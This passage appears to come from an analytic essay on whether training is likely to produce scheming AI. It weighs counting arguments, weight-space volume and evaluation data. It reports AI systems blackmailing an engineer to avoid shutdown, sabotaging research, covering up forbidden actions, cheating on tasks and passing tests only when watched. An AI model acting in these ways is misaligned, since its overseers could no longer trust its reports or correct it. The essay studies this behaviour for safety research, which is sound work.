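The parody shows that training doesn't choose uniformly among the functions that fit the data. But someone who counted this way would never expect any learner, including a person, to learn addition from examples. If all functions are equally likely, we can't infer anything about the next answer from the answers to 992 problems, just as we couldn't infer anything about the ninth from eight Bs in a row when we treated all of Eagle's sequences as equally likely. So the parody refutes one very bad measure, and we still need to ask whether every counting argument relies on a similar one.

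### Networks that researchers spoiled on purpose

Real networks can represent the overfitting functions, so we can't save the count by excluding those functions as impossible to represent. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by deliberately producing such networks. They rewarded a network both for classifying its training examples correctly and for misclassifying a second set of examples from the same source. A network with enough weights can do both, and it then does badly on further examples it has never seen.

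The test used two tasks. One was to separate two groups of points arranged in a spiral, where guessing would be right half the time. The other was to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers.

| Task | Test score after ordinary training | Test score after spoiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 98.5% | Below 53% |
| House numbers | 97.1% | 28.2% |

The spoiled networks matched the ordinary ones on the training examples, with perfect or nearly perfect scores. They also weren't hard to find. In the spiral task, Huang and colleagues started from many points along the path of ordinary training and found a spoiled network close to every one. Ordinary training had passed near all of them and ended at a network that generalised.

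Their explanation is that good networks take up far more of the space of possible weights than spoiled ones. A good network usually still classifies the training examples correctly after its weights are changed slightly, while a spoiled network soon starts to make mistakes. The region of weights that work about equally well is therefore wider around a good network.

When a network has many weights, a small difference in width between two regions makes an enormous difference in volume. If one region is 10 per cent narrower than another in every direction, its area is 19 per cent smaller with two weights. With 1,000 weights, its volume is smaller by a factor of nearly 10^46 (0.9^1,000 is about 2 × 10^−46). A search that wanders through the space is far more likely to end up in the wider region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the experiment to handwritten digits and small photographs,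 and found that spoiled networks typically occupied less volume there too.

### Counting functions or counting weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments for scheming, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Counting functions predicts overfitting, but he thinks a sound argument has to count the programs or weight settings that produce those functions. For example, a huge number of different programs can draw the one straight line that passes through a given row of points.

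The same choice mattered for the toy network with two lights. After the network passed the red-light test, counting behaviours gave a probability of 1/2 that it was aligned, while counting settings gave 5/6.

Hubinger's reply rebuts the parody. If we measure regions of weight space by volume, we should expect networks to generalise, as Huang and colleagues found. So the failure of one way of counting doesn't show that every other way fails.

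But the reply also removes the main premise of the strict argument, which was that more goals lead to scheming than don't. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals for every other goal that scores well, and that 100 weight settings produce each scheming goal while a million produce each other goal. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers 1,000 to 1 if we count goals, but are outnumbered 10 to 1 if we count weight settings. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Hubinger says that he would be happy to count weight settings, but that researchers don't yet understand them well enough to do it effectively.

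Belrose replied that the claim that more settings lead to scheming is empirical and could easily be false. Belrose also denied that the correct version would be a counting argument, because it would use the actual distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. On this view, we would calculate with known chances, as we did for the toy network's training, and would not need the principle of indifference.

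### What it was reasonable to expect beforehand

Belrose and Pope think their parody works just as well against the hazy argument. They argue that there seem to be lots of ways to overfit and still score well in training, so someone who reasons like Carlsmith should have taken overfitting seriously. Carlsmith agrees, but doesn't see this as a problem. He thinks someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would have been right to give overfitting substantial weight, because giving weight to a hypothesis that turns out to be false isn't always a mistake.

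Carlsmith returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob went out last week and chose golf, although cinemas are ten times as common. He doubts that this should change our minds much about where Bob had dinner.

We can check this with a simple model. Suppose Bob either picks a place at random, so that types with more places are more likely to be chosen, or first picks one of the three types with equal probability. We give each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and assume he uses the same method for restaurants and leisure activities.

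| | Bob picks places at random | Bob picks a type first | Overall, before we hear about golf | Overall, after we hear about golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a Chinese restaurant | 91% | 33% | 62% | 46% |

Golf was more likely if Bob picks a type first (33 per cent against 9 per cent), so hearing about it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50 to about 79 per cent. The probability of a Chinese restaurant falls noticeably, and by more than Carlsmith suggests, but remains substantial. More cases in which the numbers didn't matter would bring it closer to 33 per cent but, in this model, never below that. To lower it further, we would need evidence about Bob's taste in food, such as seeing him walk past several Chinese restaurants to reach a Mexican one.

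Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is a reason to stop relying on the number of goals, but we need other evidence to conclude that training avoids schemers. The 33 per cent is no more reliable than the 91 per cent, because it comes from indifference over types of restaurant, and someone who counted Sichuanese and Cantonese as separate types would get a different figure. Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to the hazy argument, which they say applies indifference to a poorly defined set of "ways" that training might go.

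Carlsmith asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead of the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give any particular resident about a 1/1,000 probability of being the murderer. Belrose and Pope say indifference works for dice because people design dice to land evenly, but nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer.

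This is a good objection to rejecting indifference everywhere. But we can reject it for an AI's possible goals and still use it for the murder, because the town has an agreed list of residents and there is no agreed list of possible goals.

### Why success against overfitting may not carry over

A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that avoiding overfitting took work. Early attempts to train networks probably went wrong in many ways, including overfitting, and researchers then looked for methods that avoided it. Networks now generalise, but that doesn't show it was unreasonable to expect overfitting, and nobody has put the same work into preventing scheming and seen it succeed.

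The experiments by Huang and colleagues partly support this. They trained two models with similar numbers of adjustable weights on the same 50,000 small images. Both learned the training images perfectly, but the neural network got 92 per cent of new images right, while a simpler linear model got only 49 per cent. So a model could learn its training images perfectly and still do badly on new ones, and choosing the right kind of model made a large difference. But when they trained one neural network by 13 different methods, it generalised far better than the linear model every time, so good generalisation apparently didn't depend on one special training method.

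Belrose and Pope go further and say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, since it wouldn't be economically useful otherwise. Another reader thought this misdescribed the evidence. When a network generalises badly, developers often work out what was missing from the training data, add it and try again. Deep learning's commercial success therefore depends partly on people correcting its failures.

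Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A later commenter found this encouraging, because the AI learned the intended rule even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data. But the researchers knew what to change because they could see that the AI was missing the coin.

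If we think a network will probably overfit and it then passes a test on new examples, the result is evidence against overfitting. Such a test may not reveal scheming, because a schemer tries to do well whenever it thinks it is being watched.

| Kind of network | Prior | Chance of passing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfits | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Schemes | 20% | 99% | 49.9% |
| Does neither | 20% | 99% | 49.9% |

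The test practically rules out overfitting but doesn't change the odds between the other two kinds of network. Overfitting was the main alternative to scheming, so the probability of scheming more than doubles. A real addition network is too simple to scheme, so its good results are no evidence about what more capable systems will do.

Belrose and Pope could answer that they never meant test scores as direct evidence against scheming, only as evidence that this kind of counting inference is unreliable. They are right that it is unreliable, and someone who still wants to use the strict argument has to explain why counting goals should work when counting functions failed so badly. But the table does show that we can't conclude that networks don't scheme just because they generalise well.

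Carlsmith suggests that a better version of that route would have to identify a property that training favours, and show that networks which generalise have it and schemers lack it. Behaving similarly on old and new examples can't be that property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might be simple too.

### What a probability of 0.1 per cent would require

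Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give very low credence to scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems, "perhaps 0.1% or less". Most of their essay can't support this number, because rejecting the principle of indifference removes a reason to think scheming likely but doesn't give us a reason to think it unlikely.

Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. If the counting argument had multiplied his odds by ten, removing it would leave odds of 1 to 30, or about 3 per cent. For its removal to bring his estimate down to 0.1 per cent, the argument would have to have multiplied his odds by 333. If someone had no other basis for a starting probability, removing the argument would leave no definite number.

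A factor of 333 is about 8 bits, far less than the 100 bits in Carlsmith's example, so evidence about training could justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind, but they discuss it very briefly and don't quantify it.

One argument against expecting scheming is that modern networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument is weaker for an AI that can write out its reasoning and read it back, because it can spread a long chain over many steps. Another argument is that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little under small changes in input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But a useful assistant also has to react sharply to small changes, such as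 the word "not" in an instruction.

Belrose and Pope add that the parts of the brain that process language don't secretly pursue some other aim. That may be true, but whole people sometimes do. Carlsmith's examples include politicians on the campaign trail and candidates in job interviews. Belrose and Pope may still be right about which way the evidence points, but it is hard to derive a factor of several hundred from that evidence without measurements.

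Their figure also depends on having dealt with every serious argument for scheming, and Carlsmith says they left out two. Both concern the path training takes, as well as the range of goals that could lead to scheming. In one, an AI happens to develop a long-term goal that helps it do well in training. It later realizes that it is in training and starts performing well to protect that goal. In the other, an AI that already understands its situation has a goal that doesn't quite earn the highest score, and the easiest way for training to improve the score is to turn the AI into a schemer.

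Even a small chance that one of these arguments is right would matter. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them is sound, and a 20 per cent chance of scheming if it is. This alone adds 1 percentage point to the total probability of scheming, which is ten times Belrose and Pope's upper figure.

Someone could also reject their figure without accepting the strict argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers actually train AI. A commenter there compared them to noticing that a mole is growing. A doctor should examine the mole, but its growth is already a reason to worry more.

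The two estimates are for different events. Belrose and Pope are talking about future AI systems in general, while Carlsmith assumes that developers have built a capable model that pursues goals and understands its situation. If such a model had a 10 per cent chance of being built and a 1 per cent chance of scheming once built, the probability of both would be 0.1 per cent. So somebody could accept Belrose and Pope's figure and still think scheming ten times as likely in the systems Carlsmith has in mind. But their figure and his 25 per cent could both be right only if the probability of anyone building such a model were 0.4 per cent or less.

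## Estimating the probabilities that training itself produces

Carlsmith's 25 per cent and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent are both judgements about what training tends to produce, and in principle somebody could measure that. Before training begins, a random-number generator draws a network's weights from a distribution that the developers wrote into their code. So there is already a probability measure to work with, and nobody has to assume one. Let μ₀ be this starting distribution and T the procedure that turns a starting point into a finished network. The probability that training ends in some region A of the design space is

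P(A) = μ₀(starting points that T carries into A).

If later steps of training also involve chance, such as a random order of training examples, we can treat those random choices as part of the starting point. The toy network with two lights had a distribution of this kind, which made the probability of alignment 3/4 under one training procedure and 7/8 under the other. Anyone who accepts Huemer's rule has a further reason to use such a distribution, because training explains the finished weights.

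Someone still has to choose the starting distribution. *Probability of local bifurcation type from a fixed point*, a study of randomly generated networks, points out that choosing a distribution for the weights imposes an implicit measure on the set of networks, which may bias the results. This is a problem for drawing conclusions about networks in general. But to predict the results of one developer's procedure, we should use that developer's distribution, because it is part of the procedure.

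The simplest way to estimate P(A) is to run the procedure many times and count the outcomes. If 20 runs all turn out well, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate 20 good runs in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 good runs in a row. Researchers can do that many runs for a small game-playing network, but not for the largest language models. They also need to be able to recognise a failure.

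### Random networks and trained ones

An approach that needs less computation is to study random networks and ask how closely training resembles a random choice among the networks that fit the data. Valle-Pérez and colleagues did part of this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. In the toy network, it assigns "never presses" to five of the eight settings. They argued that in many kinds of deep network the map strongly favours simple functions, so random weights produce them far more often than complex ones.

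Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues then compared random networks with trained ones in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the common form of gradient descent that uses a small batch of examples at each step. For a training set S and a function f, they estimated two probabilities.

- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that a network computes f after SGD has trained it to make no errors on S.
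- P_B(f | S) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it makes no errors on S.

Across several standard networks and datasets, the probability that training produced a function was closely correlated with that function's probability among random networks that fitted the data. The same tiny fraction of possible functions had most of the probability in both cases. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of these networks' inductive bias, their tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, comes from the parameter-function map rather than from SGD.

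They also found smaller differences between the two probabilities, which could matter for a rare outcome. If we draw settings for the toy network at random until one passes the red-light test, the probability that it is misaligned is 1/6. The two training procedures gave 1/4 and 1/8, although "never presses" is by far the most likely result under all three methods.

Theory gives some reason to expect SGD to roughly match Bayesian sampling. SGD's steps are noisy because it uses small batches. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if this noise were steady and equally strong in every direction, SGD would behave much like a standard method for sampling from a Bayesian posterior. With the right amount of noise, it would reach each low point of the error landscape with a probability proportional to the evidence for it. But SGD's actual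 noise is stronger in directions where the error changes steeply.

Partly for this reason, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. They find a weaker claim more realistic, that the chance of training ending in each separate low-error region is proportional to the region's size, regardless of how results are distributed within it.

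### How much weight space behaves like a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose also developed a way to estimate such sizes. They start with a trained network and ask how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks give the same probabilities to every output and grows as their predictions differ more. The network's neighbourhood contains every setting of the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights while the average divergence stays below a cutoff. Its local volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the initial distribution fall in this neighbourhood.

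The method estimates an ordinary volume by picking random directions, finding the distance r at which each one reaches the cutoff, and averaging rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. For the starting distribution, a similar calculation accounts for how probable the weights are along each direction.

When n is large, a few unusually long directions dominate the average. Suppose n is 1,000, and the length r is 1.1 in one direction out of every 1,000 and 1 in the rest. The true average of rⁿ is about 2.5 × 10^38, but a sample of 100 directions has a 90 per cent chance of missing the long ones and giving an average of 1. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more heavily in directions where behaviour changes slowly. Their estimates can still be far too low, but are very unlikely to be far too high.

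They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. With a cutoff of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits), they estimated the probability of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M as one in 10^360,000,000. A simplicity prior would give the same weight to a description about 1.2 billion bits long.

Yet ordinary training produced this network from a random start. We therefore can't use the probability of drawing a behaviour at random to estimate the probability that training will produce it. To estimate that, we would have to measure what share of starting points lead to the behaviour after training, rather than what share already show it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this as future work.

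Comparisons between volumes are more informative. Using the method of Huang and colleagues, they trained one image classifier normally and deliberately spoiled, or "poisoned", another. The poisoned network again ended up with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger for much of training but fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoning began to strongly affect its performance on new images. They could detect the difference even from training images on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope similar estimates will eventually help reveal scheming, though this would require knowing how a schemer's volume differs from an aligned system's.

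The estimates depend on the cutoff. For Pythia, volume grew roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so increasing the cutoff tenfold would multiply the probability by about 10^15,500,000. That would change the exponent of 360 million by only about 4 per cent. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

A more serious limit for our purposes is that local volume measures behaviour only on chosen inputs, which for Pythia were 20 passages of text. Because the method averages the divergence over the inputs, a network could differ by 5 nats on one input in a thousand and still count as the same, since this adds only 0.005 to the average. It could also behave in any way on inputs outside the sample. An aligned network and a misaligned one could therefore count as the same, as with the toy network's red-light test.

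### Moving the coin

To learn about a system's goals, researchers have to put it in situations where different goals lead to different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in the video game CoinRun away from the right-hand end of the level. The agent still went right. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The same thing happened in a maze game, where an agent that had always found cheese in the top right-hand corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

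In CoinRun, the failures became rarer as the researchers moved the coin in more of the training levels, and moving it in a few per cent of them largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent trained on these levels could find coins anywhere in new levels.

Every version of this experiment used the same network, so counting all the goals it could have would give the same answer each time. The results differed because of the training data. The experiment also lets us estimate how likely a particular training procedure is to produce an agent that heads for the end of the level instead of the coin.

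However, a score alone may not show which goal an agent has. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A routine that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could be due to its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score is weak evidence that it ever wanted the coin. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it didn't seek out the coin and kept going past it.

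### What changes a language model's behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model in Anthropic's Claude family of language models. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They averaged the results over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

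| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI discussing its ethics and values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the second kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations resembled the tests much less than the other examples did, yet they worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times larger. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on examples close to the tests can have a much narrower effect. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such examples. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

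Training a model on tasks similar to a test also makes the test less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned model passes 99 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 10 per cent. If the prior probability of misalignment is 50 per cent, a pass lowers it to about 9 per cent. If the training then teaches misaligned models to pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 49 per cent.

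Kutasov and colleagues think that the original misbehaviour came mainly from gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, the same model behaved much worse when the story called the AI by a name other than Claude. In another experiment, they trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Human writing might therefore make misalignment more or less likely, depending on what it contains and how developers use it.

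Earlier stages of training can also change the effect of later ones. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them the same final alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. To estimate P(A), we therefore need to know the whole training procedure, not just its last stage.

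Misbehaviour still occurs outside such tests. Lindsey (2026), writing for a team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey also reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes misbehaviour harder to find by reading what a model writes, so a low measured rate may partly reflect misbehaviour that researchers missed.

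### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which allows comparisons between developers. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the results varied greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

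| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and even Google's models differ by a factor of almost eight. According to Faisal, OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. A single probability of cheating for "a current AI" would leave out most of what we know. If we know who trained a model, and especially if we have results for that model, we should use that information.

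These percentages still depend on a choice of measure, this time over situations. Gray Swan averages 25 scenarios, weighting each equally. A model that cheats in a fifth of the runs in every scenario gets 20 per cent, and so does one that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other twenty. If situations like those five make up only 1 per cent of real use, the second model will cheat 1 per cent of the time and the first 20 per cent.

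How often a model cheats can also change with what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen no earlier submissions. A single rate for each trained network would miss this effect, because training had already ended and only the agents' experience differed.

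Researchers may also miss some of the cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to search other models' reasoning and actions for cheating in its evaluations, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds for this reason. Cheating also differs from having a bad long-term goal. An agent might cheat out of a habit of taking shortcuts, and a schemer might avoid cheating because it could get caught.

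### Carrying the results over to more capable systems

For an existing procedure, data like these can replace an assumed measure over goals or weights, at least for the behaviour that researchers tested. To predict a future system, we also need to know how its developers will train it. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the procedures they might use, the probability of misalignment is

P(M) = P(T₁)P(M | T₁) + P(T₂)P(M | T₂) + …

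Experiments on current systems help estimate P(M | T), but only for procedures and systems close enough to those already tried. The probability of each procedure depends on developers' plans, budgets and rules. Gray Swan's figures suggest that these can matter a great deal.

Some results carry over to somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. But existing tests could already detect these failures, so the result doesn't establish that the methods would work on a much more capable system that hides its failures.

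People often extrapolate pessimistically as well. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the claim that cheating on minor tasks signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. This may be true, but the rate of cheating on minor tasks isn't enough to establish it. Cheating can also become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm.

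Evan Hubinger, who argued for counting weight settings rather than functions, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about later ones. These views are consistent if something important changes as systems become more capable.

Suppose researchers find failure rates of 8, 4 and 2 per cent in models of size 1, 10 and 100. If the rate keeps halving with every tenfold increase, it will be 0.5 per cent at size 10,000. But suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that models of that size can recognise tests and have a real failure rate of 30 per cent. The overall probability of failure is then 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 6.4 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the trend breaks. More measurements at the three smaller sizes would make the 0.5 per cent estimate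 more precise, but would do little to settle whether the chance of a break is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Experiments on what enables a model to recognise a test, and on how it behaves when it does, would be more useful.

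## Reporting an indeterminate prior and deciding with one

If the chance of the trend breaking were 2 per cent instead of 20, the 6.4 per cent failure rate in the last example would fall to about 1.1 per cent. Until somebody determines that chance, we have to decide what to believe without a privileged measure over the possibilities. Some philosophers think we should choose a single number anyway, while others would keep a range. John Norton denies that any probability can represent complete ignorance.

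### What a willingness to bet reveals

One argument for having a single number is that people reveal one when they bet. In the May 2026 LessWrong discussion of counting arguments, the commenter who had imagined an enormous transformer proposed a bet about a separate reality whose fate doesn't affect ours. Whoever takes the bet gets a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone there, and pays one cent if it does. The commenter thought that refusing would be absurd and that accepting implies a probability distribution.

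Let p be the probability that everyone in that reality dies. For someone who cares only about expected dollars, the bet is worth taking if

1,000,000,000 × (1 − p) > 0.01 × p,

which is true of every p below about 0.99999999999. Accepting therefore shows only that someone isn't almost certain of doom. A person could accept with a p of 0.001 or 0.999, or with no exact p at all.

Finding someone's exact probability takes bets at many prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if superintelligence kills everyone in the other reality. Someone whose probability is exactly 0.5 will buy the ticket for 49 cents and sell it for 51. Someone whose probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 will buy it for less than 30 cents and sell it for more than 70, but may do neither at prices in between. The post's author described being similarly reluctant to bet at around even odds and more willing to bet at odds further from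 even.

This reluctance can have other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be wary of a bet because whoever offers it might know something they don't. Forcing people to name a single price doesn't solve the problem, because someone who says 0.8 may have no reason to prefer it to 0.7.

### Elga's argument for a single number

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses a pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability for every claim. Let H be the claim that a certain AI is misaligned. Someone offers you bet A, then immediately offers you bet B. You know about both in advance, learn nothing in between, and care only about money.

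| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Refusing both bets would be irrational, since taking both guarantees $5. Nobody with an exact probability would refuse both, because bet A has a positive expected value whenever the probability of H is below 0.6, and bet B whenever it is above 0.4. But if your probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If you then treat each bet as optional, as seems natural, you could refuse both and miss a certain gain.

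We could avoid this by betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify an exact price. We could instead require anyone who refuses bet A to accept bet B. But taking bet B has the same consequences whether or not someone offered you bet A earlier, so Elga thinks a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

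Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number to choose. He allows that the same evidence might permit several exact priors, as long as each person has only one. Someone who gives misalignment a probability of 0.02 and someone who gives it 0.9 would each take at least one of his bets.

An exact number can also hide how little somebody knew. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our world is a simulation that somebody will shut down. Pressed for figures, the cosmologist divides the range from 10^−100 to 1 into 100 bands, each spanning a factor of ten, and gives each band a 1 per cent probability of containing the true chance. A journalist averages these and reports a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the top band, between 0.1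 and 1.

A commenter pointed out that the average depends heavily on the lowest chance the cosmologist allows. If we spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude in the same way, the average is about 1 in 23 when we start from 10^−10 and about 1 in 2,300 when we start from 10^−1000. The commenter also tried the Jeffreys prior, a standard formula for priors that are meant to carry little information, which gives 1/2.

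### Keeping a set of priors

The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks the right response to ambiguous or incomplete evidence is to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". On this view, we should keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. The encyclopedia compares this set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Every member conditionalizes on new evidence.

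Suppose again that aligned systems pass an audit 90 per cent of the time and misaligned ones 30 per cent. If the committee members' probabilities of misalignment range from 0.02 to 0.9, a pass lowers them to a range of about 0.007 to 0.75. Everyone now thinks misalignment is less likely, but they still disagree widely.

If the range starts out as everything from 0 to 1, however, it stays there whatever the audit shows, because for any final probability, some prior in the range updates to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A slightly narrower range, from 0.001 to 0.999, avoids the problem, and ten independent passes lower its top to about 1.7 per cent. But if the top had started at 0.9999, it would still be about 14 per cent after those passes. Someone therefore has to decide exactly where the range ends, which is the kind of arbitrary choice that imprecise priors were supposed to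 avoid.

Roger White raised a different objection, about learning. Suppose you know a coin is fair, and your probability for some claim X ranges from 0 to 1. I know whether X is true. I write whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and cover the coin's markings so you can't tell which side is which. I toss the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

Before the toss, every member of your committee gave heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, each member's probability for heads equals their probability for X, because the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. Your probability for heads therefore ranges from 0 to 1, as it would have if "not X" had come up. This effect is called dilation. White thinks it is irrational to have an exact probability when you know you'll lose it whatever you learn.

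Defenders reply that the result makes sense for each member. When "X" comes up, a member who is certain that X is true should conclude that the coin landed heads, and one who is certain that X is false should conclude that it landed tails. The result is irrelevant only to a member who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Defenders also point out that your committee isn't in the same state after each result, even though the range for heads is the same. This makes dilation easier to understand, but an imprecise prior still lacks an advantage of an exact one, which guarantees that free information never makes your decisions worse on average.

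Carr (2019) would keep exact probabilities and represent the difficulty as uncertainty about what the evidence supports, which avoids dilation. But someone unsure whether the evidence supports a prior of 0.02 or 0.9 would need exact weights for the two figures, and choosing those weights is as hard as choosing a measure over measures.

### Norton's account of complete ignorance

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) rejects the assumption behind all these proposals that a state of complete ignorance has to be represented by a probability distribution. He keeps the principle of indifference, which most people restrict in response to its paradoxes.

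Norton starts with an example from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Indifference gives France a probability of 1/3. If we combine Ireland and Great Britain as "the British Isles", indifference gives France 1/2. Norton thinks it was reasonable to be indifferent both times, and that the answers conflict only because we required degrees of belief to add up like probabilities. He proposes a single degree of belief, I, which stands for ignorance and doesn't add up that way. France, Ireland, Great Britain and the British Isles all have it.

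Norton uses an old puzzle to argue that we can't always defend using probability by finding a reason to prefer one description. A glass contains wine and water, with at most twice as much of one as of the other. If we are indifferent over the ratio of water to wine, which lies between 1/2 and 2, the probability that there is more water is 2/3, but if we are indifferent over the ratio of wine to water, the probability that there is more wine is 2/3. The two descriptions differ only in that "wine" and "water" are swapped, so a rule like Huemer's or Collins's can't favour either.

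Some distributions treat the two ratios alike. One has a density proportional to 1/x, where x is either ratio, and makes the probability of more water 1/2. But Norton shows that this approach fails when we know even less. If we know only that a number lies between 0 and 1, we can relabel it in many symmetrical ways, and no probability distribution stays the same under all of them.

His other argument compares a claim with its negation. Suppose we are about to receive a coded message, and code 6 means "sea" in one code book and "not sea" in another. If we are completely ignorant, learning that the sender used the second book shouldn't change how strongly we believe whatever code 6 stands for. We must therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" equally strongly.

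Norton adds one more rule: if one claim implies another, the second can't have less support than the first.

1. Scheming implies misalignment, so "it schemes" has at most as much support as "it is misaligned".
2. Alignment implies not scheming, so "it is aligned" has at most as much support as "it doesn't scheme".
3. Each claim has the same support as its negation, so step 2 means that "it is misaligned" has at most as much support as "it schemes".
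4. The two claims therefore have equal support.

Not every claim can have the same probability as its negation. Such a claim has a probability of 1/2, and three mutually exclusive possibilities can't all have a probability of 1/2.

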